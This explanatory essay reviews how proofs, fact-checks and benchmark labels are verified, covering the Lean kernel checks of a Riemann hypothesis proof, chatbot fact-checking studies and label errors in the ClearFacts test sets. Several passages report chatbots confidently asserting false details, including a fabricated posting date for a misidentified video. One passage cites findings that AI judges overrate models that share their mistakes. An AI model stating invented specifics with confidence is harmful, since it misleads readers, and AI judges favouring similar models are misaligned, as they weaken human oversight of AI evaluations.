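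Lawrence Paulson, who has long worked on a rival system called Isabelle, thinks this kind of double-checking is overrated. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares it to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a specialised AI from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is decent evidence for a second checker, although the bugs came from a deliberate search, not from published proofs. Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel has complicated features built in that some other systems derive from simpler rules. This argument holds up better, since the Collatz bug was in one of those features.

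Serious bugs had been rare for years, but AI made them easier to find in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this led Breitner to create con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) gives two conditions on this guarantee. The proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains no contradiction, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

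So the kernel verifies con-leche, the checker that is supposed to guard against bugs in the kernel. This is circular, but not badly so, because a kernel bug would matter only if con-leche's proof happened to depend on it, and other checkers can test the same proof. The software that turns con-leche into a working program could also have a fault. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method.

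*A self-verifying theorem prover*, a 2009 dissertation, gives perhaps the clearest account of where such a chain can stop. It starts with a checker that people still have to trust, but that is short and simple enough for them to establish its soundness by reading and discussing it. It then builds up through eleven levels to a much more capable checker.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function is zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable version.

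The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in it and applies four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
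2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had reported this and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a lookalike. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it.

Outside mathematicians published the details of their own checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), from MIT, provides the exported proof, a 62-gigabyte file, for anyone to test. The checker Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean didn't support one type of definition in the proof, so they declined to give a verdict, as a checker should in that case.

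A separate run at the University of Waterloo also found no errors, as Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean's kernel accepts a "proof" that adds the theorem itself as an axiom.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all of them accepted it.

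Claude was involved at nearly every stage. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used it to run their checks. This would be a serious problem if Claude had been judging the proof by reading it. But nanoda and Lean's official kernel are separate programs by other developers, and anyone can download the exported proof and check it with them without using Claude.

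People can be certain that a proof is correct without understanding it. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three companies' AI tools. As of late November, the guide still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove, although the Lean code proves everything.

### What the kernel can't check

The Lean manual warns that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

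for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem is about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion about them is provable, because no such numbers exist.

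For the Riemann hypothesis, people need to read only about twenty lines, including the statements of a more general version. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Mathlib's version excludes the negative even numbers, as usual, and adds a clause that excludes the number 1.

David Loeffler, whose later paper with Michael Stoll, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), describes the work, first announced a version without the clause about 1. In ordinary mathematics, zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires a value everywhere, and its convention that 1 ÷ 0 = 0 happens to give zeta a value of about −0.977 there. If that value had been 0, the statement without the clause would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. Two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The value isn't 0, so the clause makes no difference, but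 noticing the risk required an understanding of the mathematics.

The twenty lines also depend on Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, the zeta function and much else. Over 700 people have contributed to Mathlib, and it contains proofs of many familiar facts about these objects, including the zeros of zeta at negative even numbers. These proofs help test the definitions, because a badly wrong definition would probably give a wrong result somewhere.

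Other theorems are much harder to vet. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. In October 2026, OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with verified code could easily assume so.

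The written proof can differ from the formal one as well. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But Lean hasn't checked the argument that people will read. Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. Experts can still settle what twenty particular lines mean, but this result counts against any plan to automate the translation and stop reading the output.

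### Claims about the world

Outside mathematics, translation is even harder, and some facts, such as the year the Tarnwick Bridge opened, don't follow from any axioms. If someone added the premises that the county's records give 1936 and that the records are correct, a solver would prove that the bridge opened in 1936. But it would not check whether the records are correct, which is what a careful reader would want to know.

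Logic can still catch some mistakes in ordinary text, such as calling a rise from 6,000 vehicles a day to 9,000 a doubling, or saying that a bridge closed for repairs two years before it opened. But it is little help with a claim such as "The bridge revived the town's economy." Someone would first have to decide what counts as a revival, collect the figures and work out what would have happened without the bridge, which would leave almost nothing for a solver to do.

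## Professional fact-checkers as the standard, and who checks them

Professional fact-checkers check politicians' statements, news stories and viral pictures. They might be able to settle questions that a proof checker can't, such as whether a bridge revived a town's economy. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) write in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* that fact-checkers consult primary sources such as official statistics, interview experts, and can spend hours or days on one verdict. Researchers who test automated checkers on news usually treat these verdicts as the correct answers.

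### Looking up the answer

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the models had to pick the label PolitiFact had given. Without evidence to consult, the standard models had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Random guessing would score at most 0.17, so the weakest models did no better than guessing.

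The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, a program added the three, six or nine most similar summaries to the prompt. The best macro F1 rose from 0.27 without the summaries to 0.90 with them, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The summary of the article about the claim itself was among the top three for 96% of claims, and among the top nine for 98%. In nearly every case, the prompt contained the answer, and the model only had to find the right summary and copy its label. DeVerna and colleagues are open about this format, but they conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because a model that has found the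 label doesn't need to reason about the evidence. A better test would remove the verdicts and conclusions, or supply only the sources that PolitiFact's journalists used.

Web search can also lead a model to the published answer. The version of GPT-4o with search scored 0.50 higher than the version without it, and 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Google's Gemini models rarely gave a link, and search lowered their scores.

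Looking up old verdicts is still useful, since politicians repeat themselves and old hoaxes come back. DeVerna and colleagues searched their database with each claim's original wording and the name of the person who made it, so a reworded claim might be harder to match. A lookup also doesn't help with a claim that nobody has checked yet.

### Claims less than a day old

Arya and colleagues designed their checker, RealTiCheck, for new claims. It searches the web for news about a claim, uses a language model to judge whether each article supports it, and combines the results into one verdict. On existing test sets it had a macro F1 of 0.81. Keeping only articles from mainstream news raised macro F1 by 5.9%, keeping only relevant articles raised it by 14.7%, and doing both raised it by 19.1%. The mainstream filter may also keep out some of the model-written pages that can mislead checkers that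 search the web.

The researchers expected a majority vote among the articles to work well, but an adjustable threshold often did better. Suppose a search finds eight relevant articles and three of them, or 37.5%, support the claim. RealTiCheck returns "supported" if the threshold is 25%, but not if it is 75%. News organisations often have nothing to report about a true claim in its first few hours, so requiring a majority may reject too many true claims.

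For the more realistic test, seven professional fact-checkers spent six days judging 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old. At the 75% threshold, the professionals agreed with 88% of RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts. At the 25% threshold, its F1 for supported claims was 0.83, rising to 0.87 on claims where the professionals were unanimous.

This is a much better test than one on old PolitiFact claims, because a claim is unlikely to have a published verdict on the first day. But these figures measure how well RealTiCheck recognises supported claims, and a high F1 for the more common label is easy to get. If the professionals had supported 71% of the claims, a program that called everything "supported" would also score 0.83. The unanimous claims were presumably easier. The professionals also had only the evidence available that day, so they might have reached some different verdicts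 a week later.

### Asking Grok

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of a professional fact-checker. On X, users can reply to a post and tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.7 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. By comparison, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, cite an estimate that all the world's fact-checking organisations together produce 110,000 fact-checks a year.

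In the first version of their study, Renault and colleagues compared the bots with professionals on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a professional 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A later version used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that version's agreement rates as 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the professionals.

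On that measure, Grok-3 is about as close to a professional as another professional is. Its verdicts may not be as good, though, because an agreement rate doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. Two professionals might disagree mostly over whether a post is false or merely misleading, while a chatbot with the same agreement rate might call some hoaxes true. The two bots agreed with each other on only 52.6% of posts, but *@Grok Is This True?* counts just 13.6% as strong disagreements, where one said true and the other false.

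To see what people ask about, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. By contrast, professional fact-checkers' "True" or "Mostly True" verdicts make up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those by Snopes, another American fact-checker. Grok's own verdicts are an unreliable basis for the 51.4%, but Perplexity's verdicts on a sample gave a similar figure, 50.2%.

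A checker tested on PolitiFact's claims may therefore cause more false alarms than its developers expect. If it wrongly rejects 20% of true claims, it would make 22 such mistakes among 1,000 claims with PolitiFact's proportion of true claims, and about 103 among 1,000 posts like those put to Grok.

Grok also gives readers little to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of its answers named a source or linked to one. Another 60% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence.

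### What readers come to believe

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by language models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their reactions depended on their politics, but this didn't happen with Perplexity. People may therefore reject a correct verdict because of who makes the chatbot.

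In an earlier experiment by DeVerna and his co-authors, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), participants became less likely to believe true headlines that the model had wrongly labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines when the model was unsure. Fact-checks by people improved participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The model is now very old, but the way it misled people is still relevant, because people may read "unsure" as mild support.

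AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that people who used chatbots to research political issues came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to the same extent as people who used an internet search. On this evidence, asking a chatbot usually leaves people better informed than not asking anyone.

The chatbots' accuracy depends partly on the professionals they might replace. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes missed manipulated wartime images, and that some of its correct answers cited professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language service Factnameh. Volunteers on X also write corrections, through a system called Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou found that fewer people contributed notes in the three months after Grok arrived. If people stop writing corrections because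 a chatbot answers faster, it will have fewer of them to draw on.

### Full Fact's list of errors

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has measured how much chatbots rely on its work. In February 2026, its reporters began asking several chatbots about claims just before publishing articles on those claims, and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all treated a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real.

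Each of the 39 entries in the list can cover up to four models. Full Fact recorded 33 of the entries before its article came out and six afterwards. Some chatbots corrected themselves by citing the new article. All the models that had been wrong about the plane window got it right on the second attempt. Other chatbots repeated their mistakes, and Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

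OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used an API, a channel for software developers, rather than the apps that most people use. X didn't respond. The objection is reasonable because an app may use a different model or search the web differently. Full Fact replied in its article that it can't tell which version people get in the apps. That is a reason for caution about any test of chatbots, but reporters could have typed the same questions into the apps and recorded the answers.

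Google also said that the Gemini models were out of date. Two of the three were from the older 2.5 generation, but this makes little difference to the list as a whole, because only three of the 33 entries from before publication involve no model besides those two. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from what was then Google's newest generation, appears in seven entries, ChatGPT in nine and Grok in 23.

Google said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google tried them after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the retest was much easier than the original test. It shows that Gemini's website could debunk the claims once someone else had checked them.

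OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This matters because 27 of the 33 entries are about pictures or videos, and a model that can't open a link has to guess from the text around it. That excuses some wrong guesses but not the models' confidence, because a model that can't see a video should say so. ChatGPT, for example, identified a clip of a fire in Glasgow as one from a particular street in Tel Aviv, and gave the date on which an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted it.

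The list shows that current chatbots can be confidently wrong about fresh viral content. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, and it chose claims that its reporters already thought worth checking. In a different kind of test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign governments. The AI summaries above search results did less well, but they also pushed back more often than not. Such stories have usually been circulating for some time, so a chatbot can find more about them than about a picture posted that morning.

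### Full Fact's benchmark

Full Fact has since started a more systematic test. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People marked the answers by hand on five criteria:

- factuality, meaning accurate claims that represent the evidence fairly
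- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness, including whether the chatbot recognises that its information may be old
- consistency over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions

Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old policies or figures as current. Others gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it, which could mislead someone in Scotland about what they are entitled to.

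Asking the same questions every day is a good way to find inconsistency that a single test would miss, but it is less useful for estimating how often a chatbot is wrong in general. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot but covers only 22 topics. If a chatbot consistently got two of them wrong, its measured error rate would be 9%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 29%, even if the 22 were a random sample of what people ask.

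Full Fact compared the answers with reference answers it had written itself. It argues that AI companies shouldn't assess their own chatbots, and as an outside charity it is in a better position to do so. Anyone can check its reference answer about current benefit rates against a government website. But whether an answer about asylum support is balanced is partly a matter of opinion, so those scores depend on Full Fact's judgement. As an organisation of human fact-checkers, it also has some interest in finding that chatbots can't replace them.

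The charity has published the questions and reference answers, which is the most useful thing it could do about this. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises a public benchmark that others can audit, with full results. However, AI companies can now prepare their chatbots for these 22 questions, a drawback that Vectara avoids by keeping its articles secret.

### How often fact-checkers agree

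Comparing organisations' verdicts on the same claims is an easy way to look for errors, but two well-known comparisons seem to contradict each other.

Lim (2018), in *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. On those, their ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which is low by the standards of social science. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

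kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 when the two organisations agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on claims in between.

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes and found 749 claims that both had checked. About 30% of the ratings differed, but after allowing for small differences between ratings, they found one real conflict.

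Most of the contrast comes from how the researchers matched the rating scales. Suppose a politician says that traffic on the Tarnwick Bridge has doubled, when it has risen from 6,000 vehicles a day to 9,000. One organisation rates this "half true", because traffic has grown a lot, and the other rates it "false". Both found the same figures and disagree only about how to describe the exaggeration. A researcher who requires identical labels counts this as a disagreement. One who groups "half true" with "false" counts it as an agreement, and one who groups "half true" with "true" counts it as a direct conflict.

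There is no standard way to convert different fact-checking organisations' ratings to a common scale. Saju and colleagues assembled 61,514 claims in 30 languages and converted every organisation's ratings into five categories. They put "pants on fire" under "False" and "half-true" under "Partly False/Misleading". These choices are sensible, but a checking tool's measured accuracy will depend on them. In a six-label test like DeVerna and colleagues', models have the most difficulty with the middle of the scale, which is also where human fact-checkers disagree most.

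Agreement between fact-checkers also depends on which claims they choose. Arya and colleagues cite a finding that Snopes and PolitiFact had only 6.5% of their claims in common between 2016 and 2022. A claim that both choose is likely to be a famous hoax, which is easy to agree on. If nearly all the shared claims are false, much of the agreement could also arise by chance. Two organisations that rated 11% and 29% of claims "Mostly True" or better at random would still agree two-thirds of the time on which side of that line a claim belongs. Lee and colleagues found only one conflict in 749, far better than chance, which is good evidence that the two organisations rarely contradict each other on the facts. Their result doesn't cover the more than 90% of claims that only one organisation checked, and it wouldn't reveal a mistake that both took from the same source.

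### Selection and political bias

Critics of fact-checkers often accuse them of political bias. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026) describes a growing crisis of legitimacy and doubts about whether fact-checking has much influence on politics.

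Criticism of fact-checkers can mean that their verdicts are wrong or that they choose their targets unfairly. An organisation can choose unfairly even if all its verdicts are right. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. Fact-checkers examine 60 false and 20 true claims from the first party, and 20 false and 20 true claims from the second, and judge every one correctly. Their published record would show that 75% of the first party's checked claims were false, compared with 50% of the second party's, even though both parties make false claims at the same rate.

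*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that Full Fact and similar organisations look for claims that are in the news, come from prominent people, could harm someone or make a useful example. They also don't publish every investigation, which tilts the published record towards false claims and clear-cut cases. These are good reasons for choosing what to write about, but the resulting sample isn't random, so nobody should use a count of false ratings to compare the honesty of two parties or to estimate how much of public debate is false.

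Defenders of fact-checkers can point out that other methods produce a similar political pattern. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts by Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, in line with earlier studies that used judgements by professional fact-checkers and ordinary people. This is some evidence against the idea that a few newsrooms invented the pattern, but it isn't conclusive, because the bots may have learned from the fact-checkers' articles, and users chose which posts to ask about.

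DeVerna and colleagues report that the sources cited by OpenAI's search models leaned left, and that PolitiFact was the most common source. But they measured a website's leaning by the politics of the people who shared it on Twitter, which doesn't show whether PolitiFact's verdicts are fair.

The best defence of fact-checkers is that they publish their evidence. A reader who doubts a verdict can follow the links, look at the figures and ask for a correction without trusting the organisation's politics. Most of Grok's answers don't let readers do this. The defence works better for a claim about a budget figure than for a claim that a budget was "reckless". It also doesn't address how fact-checkers choose which claims to check, because the published evidence covers only the claims they checked.

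### The fact-checkers' code

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) tries to hold fact-checkers to common standards. It is part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, and introduced its code of principles in 2016. Organisations that sign the code make five commitments:

1. to be nonpartisan and fair, which includes using the same standards for every side
2. to identify their sources, so that readers can repeat the work
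3. to disclose their funding and who runs them
4. to explain how they choose, research and write their fact-checks
5. to correct mistakes openly

To gain accreditation, an organisation must sign the code and submit evidence that it meets detailed criteria under each commitment. An outside assessor, usually someone who knows journalism in the applicant's country, compares the evidence with what the organisation has published. The network's board then decides. Accreditation expires, so organisations must reapply to keep it. Readers can complain to the network if they think an organisation has broken the code.

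The network chooses the assessor, which is better than letting the applicant choose. But the network isn't fully independent of everyone it accredits, because Poynter, which runs the network, also owns PolitiFact. Accreditation has also had commercial value, since Meta required it of the fact-checkers it paid.

In 2019, Science Feedback, an organisation that checks scientific claims, rejected an anti-abortion group's statement that abortion is never medically necessary. After several US senators complained, the network found that Science Feedback should have told readers that two people who helped review the evidence held positions in advocacy organisations. The finding concerned disclosure and did not establish whether the verdict was right.

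Accreditation is therefore decent evidence that an organisation names its sources, discloses its funders and has a way to correct mistakes. These procedures should make errors less common and easier to find, but the network doesn't measure how many remain. An organisation could follow every rule and still misread the statistics in one article out of twenty. Its corrections page wouldn't show this, because a short list could mean that the work was careful or that readers missed the errors.

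Researchers nevertheless use accreditation as a sign that verdicts are accurate enough for an answer key. When Saju and colleagues added claims from after 2020 to their collection, they kept only those from organisations that the IFCN recognised or that Duke University's Reporters' Lab listed. This reduced about 51,000 claims to 43,938. The filter probably removed some poor sources, but it screened publishers rather than individual verdicts, so any mistakes in the remaining verdicts went into the answer key.

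To find an organisation's error rate, specialists would have to reinvestigate a random sample of its claims without seeing its conclusions. The specialists would make mistakes too, as experts do when they check research reports. The sample also couldn't include investigations that the organisation never published. At a day per claim, rechecking 150 verdicts would take one person about seven months. That would be expensive for a small charity, but the companies and researchers who use tens of thousands of these verdicts to test their fact-checking tools could easily afford it.

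## ClearFacts: errors in the answer keys used to test checkers

If 5% of the labels in an answer key are wrong, a perfect checker will score 95%, and a checker that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will score higher. This matters more as checkers improve, because wrong labels then account for a larger share of their apparent failures. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers programs that identify a word's intended meaning, cites evidence that label errors can change the rankings of models once they are about as accurate as the labels.

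In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in the answer keys of 14 public test sets. Each example consists of a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement, so the tests measure faithfulness to the document. The researchers corrected the wrong labels they found and moved the ambiguous examples into a separate collection, GrayFacts. The remaining examples make up ClearFacts.

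### How the researchers found wrong labels

They first had a language model discard statements that nobody could check on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." This removed about 42% of the examples. After dropping statements copied nearly word for word from the document and balancing the two labels, they had 1,749 examples. They then narrowed these down in three steps:

1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their reasoning. At least one model disagreed with the human label on about 40% of the examples, or roughly 700.
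2. Three language-model judges, all running on GPT-4o-mini, examined the reasoning behind these disagreements. One judge assessed whether it covered every part of the statement, another whether it fitted the verdict, and the last whether each step was sound. All three approved the reasoning for 344 examples.
3. Two people, from a group of five of the paper's authors, inspected each of the 344 with the model's reasoning in front of them. They answered whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

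If both people judged the reasoning correct and saw nothing debatable, the researchers counted the original label as wrong. If both judged it incorrect and saw nothing debatable, they counted a model error. They classed the rest as ambiguous, after a second look at many of the disagreements.

| | Examples | Share of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 117 | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% |

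So when a model disputed a label and the judges accepted its reasoning, the model was clearly wrong only a fifth of the time. Most of the corrections changed "not supported" to "supported". AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, contributed 47 examples labelled "not supported", but only 21 examples from that set have that label in ClearFacts.

Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the 1,749 examples and ambiguous ones 9.1%. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the original test sets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples.

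### When careful people disagree

In the first round, the two people agreed on 52.4% of the examples. Seo and colleagues treat the other 47.6% as potentially ambiguous, but some of the disagreement probably came from mistakes. In 106 examples, both people saw nothing debatable but gave opposite answers about whether the reasoning was correct.

That is 31% of the 344. If each person is wrong with probability e, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 31% gives an e of about 19%, and both people would be wrong together on about 4% of the examples. The second round covered only disagreements, so it couldn't catch those. (These were unusually hard examples, so people presumably do better on the rest.)

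Annotators in other projects have also made errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators with two rounds of training were correct about 77% of the time individually and 89% when two of them agreed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that people checking medical text for the first time missed major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two test sets for translating English into formal logic, the step Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks depend on. About 42% of the examples contained annotation errors, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

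### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the GrayFacts examples by the main reason why people might disagree:

| Kind | Share | Source of the disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document leaves something out | The document mentions "Richardson", the statement "Terry Richardson" |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The wording has several reasonable readings | A bookmaker says a tweet was a joke and meant no offence; the statement says it apologised |
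| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader needs a fact from outside the document | "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The figures differ slightly in precision | The document gives 197.9 pounds, the statement "around 198" |

The other 2.5% didn't fit any of these.

In the "Red Devils" example, a model took "Red Devils" and "United" to mean the same football club and concluded that the article supported the statement. Most football fans would agree, but an annotator who had never heard the nickname could reasonably disagree. The right label therefore depends on how much outside knowledge a checker may use, and someone has to decide that before the test. The numerical example seems much less debatable, since 197.9 is around 198.

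Instructions greatly affect how a checker judges contextually ambiguous statements. When the prompt told OpenAI's o1 to accept anything the document strongly implied, it accepted 87% of them. When a stricter prompt with nine worked examples told it to reject a statement if any information was missing from the document, it accepted 60%, but neither figure is the correct one.

An answer key without dates may also count a checker's up-to-date verdict as an error. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) labelled claims from models' answers to questions about Japanese social media rumours. They attached a reference date to each label because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time.

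### MiniCheck's fall from second to fifth

Correcting the key changed the ranking. These are the top six of the nine models that Seo and colleagues ranked, with macro F1 multiplied by 100:

| | Original key | Rank | ClearFacts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
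| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

Every score rose, but MiniCheck's rose by only 7.8 points, compared with 12.7 for o1. MiniCheck is the small specialised detector that had done well in Vectara's tests. With 1,590 examples left in ClearFacts, each score has a margin of error of roughly two points either way. The order of third to sixth place may therefore be due to chance, but o1's 4.2-point lead over MiniCheck is less likely to be.

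How the researchers chose which labels to inspect may have contributed to this lead. They corrected a label only if at least one of the four screening models had disputed it, which gives those models an advantage, so they left all four out of the ranking. But other models that make similar judgements can share the advantage. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company.

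The precaution seems good enough to prevent favouritism towards one company's models. OpenAI made o1 and two of the four screening models, but Qwen2.5 32B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose makers had no model among the four, gained 12.3 and 11.8 points, nearly as much as o1. People also confirmed every correction.

It does less for MiniCheck, the only one trained specifically for this task. If MiniCheck was right about an example and the annotators and all four screening models were wrong, nobody rechecked the label. Correcting such a label would give MiniCheck one more right answer and, if o1 had made the same mistake, take one away from o1. Closing the gap with o1 would take about 33 such corrections, which seems unlikely, but four would bring MiniCheck level with R1-Llama. MiniCheck probably belongs below o1, but its exact rank is uncertain.

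The selection also explains why models scored much worse than random guessing on GrayFacts when judged against the original labels. o1 got 9.4, the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B got 13.5 and MiniCheck got 30.9. Seo and colleagues suggest that the original test sets treated ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation is that an example could enter GrayFacts only if a screening model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were bound to do badly.

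### The 1,405 labels that nobody inspected

The researchers kept the original labels of the other 1,405 examples. All four models agreed with the label on about 1,050 of these. On the other 350 or so, a model disputed the label, but at least one GPT-4o-mini judge rejected its reasoning. The counts of 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples are therefore best read as minimums for this collection.

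Errors that people and models share are the hardest to find this way. Suppose an article says that the council approved £2 million for repairs to the Tarnwick Bridge, and a statement says that the council spent £2 million on them. A hurried annotator could easily mark the statement as supported, and so could all four models. The wrong label would then stay in ClearFacts, and a checker that correctly marked the statement as unsupported would be scored as wrong.

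A wrong label could also remain after inspection. Under the instructions, people were to answer "incorrect" if a model had reached the right conclusion through seriously flawed reasoning. If both people did so, the example counted as a model error and kept its original label.

Seo and colleagues say that preliminary experiments found few remaining problems, but they don't give a figure. If 5% of the uninspected labels were wrong, there would be another 70 errors. Two people could inspect a random sample of 150 of these labels in about 20 hours of combined work, at four minutes per person per example. Finding no errors would suggest a rate below 2%. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* mentions an earlier project that used disagreement between models to find suspect labels and included a control sample.

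The people who inspected the 344 examples weren't fully independent of the models either. They read a model's argument against the label but no argument for it. The instructions also encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, but not to trust it completely.

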